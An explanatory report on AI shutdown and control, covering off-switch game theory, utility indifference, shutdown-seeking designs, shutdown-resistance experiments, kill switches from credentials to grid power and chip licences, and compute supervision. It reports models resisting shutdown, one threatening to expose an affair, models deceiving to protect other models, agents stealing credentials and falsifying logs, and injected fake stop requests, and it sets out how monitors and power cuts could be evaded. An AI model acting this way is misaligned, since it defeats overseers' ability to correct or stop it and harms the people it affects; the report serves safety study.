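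Suppose a coding agent has written a fix for a bank's payment software. It thinks there is a 95% chance that the fix works, which is worth +10 to the bank, and a 5% chance that it breaks something, which is worth −20. Installing the fix immediately has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. An engineer with perfect judgment would allow a good fix and block a bad one, so leaving the decision to the engineer has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which is 1 higher.

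Now suppose that the engineer makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the repair is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.95 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.05 × 20 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

This is more than 8.5 only if e is below 1/10.5, or about 9.5%. If the engineer errs 5% of the time, deferring is worth about 9.0, so the agent waits. At 15%, deferring is worth only about 7.9, and the agent does better by installing the repair without permission.

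### Why confidence erodes deference

In this example, the engineer errs mostly by blocking good repairs, because most repairs are good. The more confident the agent is in its work, the fewer bad repairs it expects the engineer to catch and the more good ones it expects the engineer to block. The payoffs below are the same as before, and only the agent's confidence changes.

| Agent's confidence that the repair is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which the agent stops deferring |
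|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An agent with no doubt would defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off-switch. But an overconfident machine would treat a competent adult the same way.

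They also solved a more general case, in which the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow an act as its value rises, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. More doubt (σ²) on the machine's part strengthens the case for deferring to the person, as long as the person's choices follow the real value of the act, and a stronger opinion (|μ|) weakens it.

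Designers cannot solve the problem by making a machine doubt everything, because it would then be unable to pick out anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a machine's doubt lowers the value of its work, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. Their model also assumes that the machine can learn about U, the value of its action to the person, only from that person. They note that a machine with another source might disable the switch, learn U from that source and then decide for itself.

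### Unreliable answers and private knowledge

A machine can doubt a person's answer even if the person is perfectly sensible. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

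Designers wanted the machine to be unsure of its goal because they could not write down the right goal themselves. Neth's deeper objection is that once answers can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on the beliefs it starts with, and those are probably just as hard to get right. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms part of this by proving that a machine without uncertainty will disable its switch if the person's judgement is imperfect.

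Even a perfect judge may not be enough if the machine knows something that the person does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
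|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on the old system, where a crash would be damaging, and agreeing on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The best arrangement for both is for the assistant to run old-system code without asking and ask only about new-system code, which raises the average to 1.75 but leaves the person out of half the decisions.

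Garber and colleagues prove that a machine can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows, and that a machine never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. In some cases, giving the person more information makes the machine defer less. These results matter most for very capable systems, which may have far more information than the people overseeing them.

All these models also make the optimistic assumption that the machine wants what is good for the person. A system with some other aim would learn nothing useful from being switched off. If it gained 10 points from the bank repair whether or not the repair worked, an honest engineer could only lower its score.

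### Making a machine indifferent to its switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to change what the machine values. In *Corrigibility*, they call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual reasons to resist. They wanted an agent that shuts down safely when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and passes the same behaviour on to any new systems it builds. They conceded in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work, that no proposal had met all these requirements and that the problem was still "wide-open".

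Their main candidate was utility indifference. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had introduced the idea with the example of a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An intelligent AI would try to gain control of the detonator or the guard, unless it did not care whether the explosion happened.

The designers make the agent indifferent to being switched off by giving it a compensating reward. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from finishing its work and 5 from shutting down. The designers credit it with another 95 whenever somebody presses the off-switch. It now expects 100 either way, so it would not give up a point to prevent the press.

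The agent would not give up a point to keep the button working either. It has no reason to repair a loose wire, or to avoid breaking the wire if that is the quickest way to do its job. The compensation also has to be exact. At 94 points the agent gains slightly by preventing the press, and at 96 it gains by provoking one. The right figure changes whenever the agent's prospects do.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the related problem of how to stop a machine from learning to avoid interruptions. For example, a warehouse robot might learn by trial and error, earning points for moving boxes, while staff stop it whenever it heads outdoors. If it links the lost points to what it was doing near the staff, it may learn to work where they cannot reach it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' summary of the solution, designers treat each interruption as a forced change of behaviour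 and use an "off-policy" learning method, which can learn about the best course of action while the robot follows a different one. With some limits on how often people interrupt, the robot eventually behaves as though nobody had ever interfered.

This is called safe interruptibility, and it deals only with what a machine learns from being interrupted. A machine that can plan may work out that a switch could end its task without ever being interrupted, and its best plan for reaching its goal may still include avoiding the switch. Today's language models, for example, learn about off-switches from their training text before anyone interrupts them.

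A more recent design is meant to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who in 2026 trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where a button postponed shutdown. The agents learned to choose randomly between a short run and a long one, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either. Thorstad objects that such agents miss opportunities. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while an indifferent one averages about 50. People could avoid much of this loss by setting the running time themselves, but that would be harder with a robot that has to recharge its own battery or avoid traffic.

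### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. To make it do tasks, its owners would put the shutdown button behind a barrier and give the AI access once the tasks are done. For instance, they could lock the button in a safe that opens only to someone able to break codes. An AI without that skill would have to finish its tasks to be shut down, but one that developed it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the button acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Goldstein and Robinson also expect this goal to be easier to train than utility indifference, because developers can reward the AI whenever it shuts down and don't have to calculate an exact compensation.

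Soares and colleagues had objected that an AI whose goal is to be switched off would manipulate people into doing it, perhaps by behaving as badly as it could. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a safe way to fail. If an AI hired to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures instead, its owners can turn it off and adjust the next version. They could also reduce its computing power gradually, so that misbehaving would be a less efficient way to get switched off than doing its job. The reply is reasonable for disturbing pictures, but much weaker for an AI whose first act of misbehaviour could kill people.

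Conitzer proposes giving an AI the primary goal of shutting itself down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI would run in a deliberately weak sandbox inside a strong one, with a shutdown button between the two. Any ability that worries the designers should be enough for the AI to escape the weak sandbox. If they fear that it might gain free access to the internet, they could set up a public web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits.

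Conitzer acknowledges several ways the arrangement could fail. An AI might destroy a great deal else in shutting itself down, or first build other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Its owners might be the weaker point, because they would be tempted to restart it behind a stronger barrier each time it shut itself down, until the tripwire no longer detected anything. Or the arrangement might work so well that society came to depend on an AI that later reached the button and shut itself down.

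Goldstein and Robinson accept that training might instil an unintended goal, and that a dangerous AI could behave well in tests to be released. Utility indifference and the neutral coin collectors face the same difficulty, because both require developers to give a system a precise preference and be sure that it has it. Nobody can yet do this with a large language model, so experiments on existing models only test how the models behave when somebody tries to stop them.

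### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an organisation that campaigns to keep AI under human control, ran the best-known of these experiments in 2025. ScienceAlert reports that it tested 13 models from companies including OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google. Palisade gave the models a series of mathematics problems in a sandbox. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and went on to answer later problems.

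According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in between 88% and 95% of runs. Palisade then told the models explicitly to allow the shutdown:

| Instruction in the user's message | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow yourself to be shut down | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| The same, even if the task is unfinished | not given | not given | 67% |
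| The same, with priority over any other instruction | not given | not given | 2% |

Other conditions gave different results. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under a stricter instruction. Palisade tried its instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. This may explain the difference. If so, an operator cannot assume that a rule that works in one place will work in the other.

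### Resistance or confusion

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that Palisade's test had left unclear which instruction the models should follow. The models had been told to finish the problems, but they also received a message saying that they were about to be shut down. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test that the team built, with a stricter measure that counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure.

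Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained what complying involved, compliance reached 100%. It stayed at 100% when they told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. All three models also complied every time if the request came after they had finished the problems.

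These results are strong evidence against a survival drive, which should have appeared when the team threatened to wipe the model. They do not prove that resistance never happens, since a model that fails 0.1% of the time would have more than a one-in-three chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. The setting was also artificial. Gemini's written reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of its failures in the first version and 89% in the version with a warning.

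Palisade replied that it had never claimed to have found a survival drive. It agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish their task, but pointed out that some still resisted when told to put shutdown first. It also argued that the right wording can remove almost any particular behaviour. In its view, the harder question is why a model behaves as it does, which neither set of experiments answered.

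A commenter on Google DeepMind's article argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its mathematics is following the same reasoning as Russell's coffee machine. On this view, the clearer instructions worked because current models give explicit orders more weight than that reasoning, and they might not always do so. One of the article's defenders distinguished a model that protects a task it has just received from one that has learned in training to preserve itself generally, and thought the evidence supported only the former. The distinction matters because clear instructions can fix the first behaviour, but a system with general reasons to stay on might follow them only while somebody was watching.

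Similar behaviour has since been seen outside the mathematics test. In February 2026 Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance on a physical robot, and found in simulated trials that explicit instructions reduced the resistance but did not end it. Thorstad recalls an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 learned from invented emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports research in which models used deception to keep other models from being shut down, although nobody had told them to pursue a goal at all costs. This is a problem for companies that use one AI to monitor another, because the monitor might cover for the system it is supposed to report.

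### Stop requests that a model can check

Most of these studies used a single invented situation. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports much broader tests. The researchers inserted a request to stop into records of coding agents at work and observed how a model responded. The records came from two standard sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real programmers' sessions. Seven models each faced 50 tasks from each collection, with six different requests inserted at ten points, for a total of 63,000 tests.

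The models could use a digital signature to check whether a request came from their real operator. A model failed if it refused, postponed the shutdown or carried on working. Failure rates were 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the real sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each failed at most 0.3% of the time on all three.

The researchers also ran a smaller version without signatures, with 300 requests for each model on each set of test tasks. In a further test, they hid false stop requests in files and query results that the models had to read. In that test the right response was to keep working. These are the Terminal-Bench results:

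| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

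Without signatures, a model that stops readily for its operator may also stop for anyone who can insert a sentence into a file. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models most likely to obey genuine stop requests, but it was also the easiest to fool with fake ones. Fable 5 was hard to fool but ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests when they were unsigned. It obeyed all of them when they were signed. These results fit Neth's argument that doubt about a signal weakens the case for deferring to it, although nobody built these models to calculate expected values. They also suggest that companies could make an inexpensive improvement by signing their stop commands.

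Signatures did not remove the problem, however. In the real programmers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some of these were trivial. In nearly a fifth of all failures in these sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. In about a quarter, the model put its task first. When warned that the budget was almost used up and ordered to stop at once, models sometimes hurried to continue their work instead. Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget."

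The 2026 rates are far below Palisade's, but they are weak evidence that newer models are safer because the two studies measured different things. Palisade's models could interfere with the shutdown itself, while the 2026 models only had to respond to a request, and the researchers blocked any commands they tried to run. Even at a rate of 0.3%, 30 out of 10,000 agents would keep working after a stop request.

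Tests built from real sessions have partly eased the realism problem. Two other AI models rated how much each set of sessions looked like an evaluation. On average, they gave these tests 0.79, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 for the two standard sets. Genuine sessions scored about 0.81, so the tests looked no more like an evaluation to the two models than ordinary work did.

Biyani and colleagues point out a more serious limit, which is that an agent could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never sending a stop request. Their tests also cover only the goals a user has just given a model, not any it may have acquired in training. Thorstad's complaint about earlier experiments applies here too, because none of the tasks involved a catastrophe or even serious harm.

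An operator can end an agent's process without asking it to stop, so the agent's willingness to comply with a request does not matter. The shutdown may still fail if the agent has already used its access to interfere with the switch or to start a copy somewhere else.

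## Whether cutting software, network, chips or power stops a system in time

An operator can end a model's process without its agreement, but this helps only if people notice the problem, decide to act and use a working switch before the system does irreversible harm or starts a copy that the switch cannot stop. Using the switch is usually the fastest of these steps. A circuit breaker opens in a fraction of a second, whereas OpenAI took about a week in July 2026 to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

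### Six steps from an alarm to a blackout

In an October 2026 paper from Brown University, Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most expensive and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough. |
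| Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud company | It has passwords or accounts that nobody knows about. |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control. |
| Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems. |
| Force others to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the building's owner | Officials must reach many private companies, and one missed route is enough. The legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both. |
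| Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system is using computers abroad. |

Stopping a system in time depends on somebody first detecting a problem. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring it used for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

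Revoking credentials is a quick and precise response. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can block a single request, one agent or a whole company account. But an operator can revoke only the credentials it controls. During the July attack, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials unrelated to OpenAI and shared them with other agents. Shutting down the model has a similar limit, because programs that an agent has already started on other people's computers can keep running.

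Companies may also be slow to use the switches they have. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that it is hard to get a company to shut down a system that earns it money, and that developers found reasons to dismiss cases in which models planned to steal their own weights. The record from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic withdrew two models in June under a government order, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack but not after the warning signs in May.

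Colgan and colleagues point out that failures among the six steps would not be independent. If they were, and each of the first five steps failed one time in five, all five would fail together in only about one emergency in 3,000. But a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or break into the computers that would carry it out. It could also defeat all six steps at once by sending its operators false records, so that nobody would try any of them.

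### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Since the July attack, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that the monitoring tools are designed to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Up to an hour could therefore pass between detection and a pause.

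Shutting the agents down within an hour would have been fast enough in July. They shared the Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, first ran code on the company's servers on 11 July and gained much wider access on 12 July. But agents can also act much faster. When one of them hesitated to run unauthorised code, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes to do so.

OpenAI is working towards graded responses to problems, with fully automatic shutdown for severe ones. It has set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use.

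All these times start when a monitor detects something. According to Fortune, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that written reasoning can mislead a monitor, and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. A model that learned to do so anyway could work for days without triggering the 30-minute rule.

### When cutting the power would help

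Colgan and colleagues base their case for a power cut on a moderately capable system that no developer can switch off, but that runs on hardware people can find. They do not base it on a threat to civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in such an emergency.

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials for itself through the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of them. It also starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. False logs keep the firm from noticing any of this.

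The developer cannot stop this agent, and revoking its known credentials would leave it with ones people don't know about. But it still depends on machines in one building, so cutting their power would stop it.

The example works only because the agent has not moved. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer themselves quickly to almost any device. They write that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

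How common this kind of emergency would be depends on how AI develops. The forum post *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI* argues that if AI abilities remain very uneven, the first dangerous systems may still have weaknesses that people can exploit. If AI improves very suddenly, the first system to pose a serious threat might leave people no chance to respond.

If a system had spread around the world, the remaining options would be much cruder. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines a global internet shutdown, specialised AI tools and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which damage electronics over a wide area. Shutting down the internet or setting off a pulse would also disable many of the services people need in an emergency.

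### Why data centres keep running without the grid

Even in the middle-range case, an order to cut the power might not work. Colgan and colleagues identify five ways it could fail, including trouble locating the machines, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty.

The machines running a dangerous system are hard to find, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Sites that could run the system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than sites that could have trained it.

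Backup power is a problem because data centres are built to keep running when the grid supply is interrupted. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes how in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. When the grid voltage drops, batteries take over instantly and can run the computers for a short time, long enough to start the backup generators. Some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries. Many also count disturbances, typically switching to backup power after three in a minute and staying on it until somebody reconnects them to the grid by hand.

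Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has a very high concentration of data centres, has had several incidents that show the equipment at work:

- In July 2024, a failed part on a transmission line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power, and most of that demand stayed off the grid for hours.
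- In July 2026, a wire pulled loose from another line. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation for the regional grid operator PJM, reports that about 3,800 megawatts switched to backup power, roughly three times what Colossus 2 can draw. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes.
- In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. State regulators reported that the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

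In the two transmission-line incidents, the data centres disconnected themselves from a grid that could still supply them. The fire is a better guide to a forced disconnection, and in that case the backup systems lasted for days.

Someone inside the building can switch off the backup generators as well as the main supply, but an operator willing to do that can shut down the facility without the utility's help. The utility needs to cut grid power mainly when the operator is unwilling or unable to act, and in that case the generators will probably keep running.

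Some future sites will have no grid supply to cut. According to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026), Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data centre in West Texas that would operate off the grid, and Microsoft and Chevron are developing one of about 2 gigawatts nearby. To stop one of these from outside, officials would have to interrupt its gas supply.

Cutting power to many large sites at once would also disturb the grid. When demand suddenly falls, voltage and frequency rise, which can damage equipment. The July 2026 incident removed nearly 4% of the demand on PJM's network within about a minute. PJM says its operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, with no significant effect on reliability. They would probably cope with losing any one data centre, but a nationwide shutdown would need coordination with the grid operators.

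### What American law allows

Getting legal authority to cut an AI system's power may take longer than physically disconnecting it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American electricity rules make no provision for such an urgent disconnection, or for an industrial site whose activities could suddenly endanger people thousands of miles away.

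The powers officials use are meant to maintain the electricity supply. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their backup generators, which left more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Such an order takes a data centre off the grid, but its computers keep running on generator power.

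Plans for managing power shortages could make data centres harder to shut down by cutting grid power. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* reports that in August PJM proposed cutting power first to new data centres of 50 megawatts or more unless they brought their own generation. The plan would have rewarded companies for installing equipment that keeps a data centre running when grid power is cut. *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that federal regulators rejected a plan of this kind in October.

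Regulators have also ordered NERC to write its first enforceable standards for data centres by the end of 2026. Its draft rules would register sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect to high-voltage lines. A register would help officials find the largest facilities, but a dangerous model could run at a much smaller site. The standards concern grid reliability, and later ones, expected in 2027, are meant to keep data centres connected through brief disturbances.

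Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route if the companies involved will not act voluntarily. A judge could order an operator to shut down its facility, including its generators, which a utility cannot do. But officials would first have to identify the facility and convince the judge that the system was out of control, perhaps with no sign of a problem in the operator's logs. Heatmap notes that the process could give the system time to copy itself elsewhere.

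Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. That is a fair criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act, under which standards for carrying out a shutdown are voluntary. It applies less to Sobel's British amendment, which would require shutdown equipment and regular rehearsals.

### Chips that need permission to run

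An off-switch inside the chip would avoid the problem of backup power, because a generator cannot supply a missing licence. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. Such a licence could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number, a tamper-resistant meter and a public key. The key lets the chip check the licensing authority's signature but not produce one.
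2. The authority issues a licence for that chip, stating how long it may run or how much computing it may do. A serial number prevents anyone from using the licence twice. The authority signs the licence with a private key that it keeps secret.
3. The chip checks the signature and both numbers, then starts work while its meter counts down.
4. Before the allowance runs out, the chip's owner requests another. The authority either signs a renewal or withholds it.
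5. If no valid renewal arrives, the chip stops when the meter reaches zero.

An ordinary shutdown command works only if it reaches the machine. Under a licence, the machine needs continuing permission from the authority to run, so a system that cut its link to the authority would soon shut itself down.

The length of the licence determines how quickly the switch works. If the authority stops renewing licences at a random moment, a chip will keep running for half a licence period on average. That is 15 days for a 30-day licence, but 30 seconds for the one-minute signal that Nitzberg suggests. For a million chips, daily licences would need about 12 signatures a second and one-minute licences about 17,000. Computers could manage either, but with one-minute licences a five-minute network fault would stop every chip it cut off.

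In Aguirre's version in Keep the Future Human, a chip's permission to run can expire after a set amount of computing instead of a set time. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an allowance of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations would last about an hour at full speed, or ten hours at a tenth of that speed. This is a good way to cap a training run but a slower way to stop an agent, which may do serious harm with little computing. To address this, Aguirre proposes issuing small allowances, so that a model needs almost continuous permission. Chips could also have a fixed list of other chips they may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster even if nobody noticed anything wrong.

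Parts of this already exist. Phones and some laptops accept only approved operating systems, and Aguirre points out that manufacturers already lock and unlock features remotely, even on data-centre processors. Aguirre considers this enough for a first version, but the Center for a New American Security says today's mechanisms would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

How much protection the chips need against tampering depends on who might attack them. A government or company that owns a chip can take it to a laboratory and spend months altering it. An AI system running on the chip usually has no physical access to it, although it might find a flaw in the chip's software or persuade a person to help. A licence might therefore be a useful off-switch for a runaway model even if it could not enforce a treaty against a determined state.

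Forging a licence should be practically impossible without the private key, so an attacker would more likely steal the key or deceive the people who use it. Aguirre's option of requiring several signatures protects better against theft than against deception, because every signatory may rely on the same false report that a data centre is doing ordinary work. Like every other switch, the licence works only if someone realises they should withhold it.

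Chips that companies have already bought are a more immediate weakness. Manufacturers cannot add new hardware to them, and owners might refuse a software update that lets someone else turn their chips off. A stolen or escaped model could run on these older chips for as long as they lasted. The Center for a New American Security also says that countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate to build the off-switch into all of those chips. That would require tracking chips worldwide.

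### How much time a limit can buy

A simple limit on outgoing traffic could help much sooner. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the system, or a thief, tries to send them out of the data centre. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry them in about 13 minutes. If the operator has capped all outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, the transfer takes about nine days.

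| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to send 1 terabyte | Share sent after 30 minutes | Share sent after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | All | All |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 23% | All |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2% | All |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 0.2% | 22% |

If staff took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows, they would pause the model about 17 minutes after the whole file had left over the fastest connection. With the strictest cap, they could take the whole weekend and still keep most of the file from leaving, and even a court order might arrive in time. To get the same protection by responding faster instead, the company would have to detect and stop the transfer within seconds.

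Limits set in advance therefore matter more than a switch used late. Traffic caps, expiring credentials and expiring chip licences all work even before anyone suspects a problem. The forum essay *Can't we just unplug it?* similarly treats faster shutdown of servers and data centres as a minor help compared with anticipating dangers and building cautiously.

The cap has to apply to the total traffic leaving the building. A file that takes nine days to send over one route capped at 10 megabits a second would take 22 hours over ten such routes. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would shorten the nine days to about two.

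How much a bandwidth limit interferes with a model's use depends on what the model does. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so a limit of 10 megabits a second could still allow about 300,000 tokens a second, enough for 6,000 people each receiving 50 a second. That is easily enough for a laboratory testing an unreleased model, but not for a service that has millions of customers or one that produces video.

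A cap on traffic also does almost nothing to stop an attack on somebody else's computers. The commands for a break-in may be only a few kilobytes, which even the slowest connection in the table would carry in a few thousandths of a second. To prevent such an attack, the operator has to decide in advance which addresses the agent may contact and block all others.

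## Whether all large-scale AI can be brought under supervision

Traffic caps, chip licences and off-switches work only at supervised sites. Plans for worldwide supervision therefore assume that powerful AI needs large facilities and that governments can find them. These are good assumptions about training today's largest models, but weaker ones about smaller training runs and about running existing models.

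### Why large sites are hard to hide

The most advanced AI chips come from very few places. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, Scher (2025) tentatively estimated that about three factories make the main processors. Inspectors could count everything that leaves so few factories. China has its own supply chain, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

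The chips also use a lot of electricity. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, so it requires substations and power lines that satellites can photograph. It also gives off heat that thermal cameras can detect. A government could bury the power lines, but the digging would be slow and visible.

These signs are weaker at smaller sites. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgments about how easy sites are to find with their estimates of how quickly each could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft's ban on training begins. The power figures cover only the chips.

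| H100s at one site | Power | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | Probably difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | Harder still | 2 years |

Sites with about 1,000 chips are the most worrying. They use no more electricity than a large office building might, but could complete a banned training run in under two weeks. To find them, governments would have to rely mainly on sales records, inspections and informants, such as the technicians who install the cooling.

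### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of 20 million H100s, of which about 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips alone equalled 2 million H100s, a tenth of the total sold by the end of 2025.

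Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Of the computing power shipped since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US and Chinese governments could therefore bring roughly four-fifths of that computing power under supervision without anyone else's help.

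Supervising only the best-known laboratories would leave out most of the AI chips in operation. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s at the end of 2025, less than two-fifths of the total. Inspectors would also have to cover the cloud companies and their many other customers.

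A treaty needs a very accurate count of AI chips because the total is so large. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of 20 million H100s, they would miss 20,000. Anyone who gathered those chips in one place could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

### How many chips have gone missing

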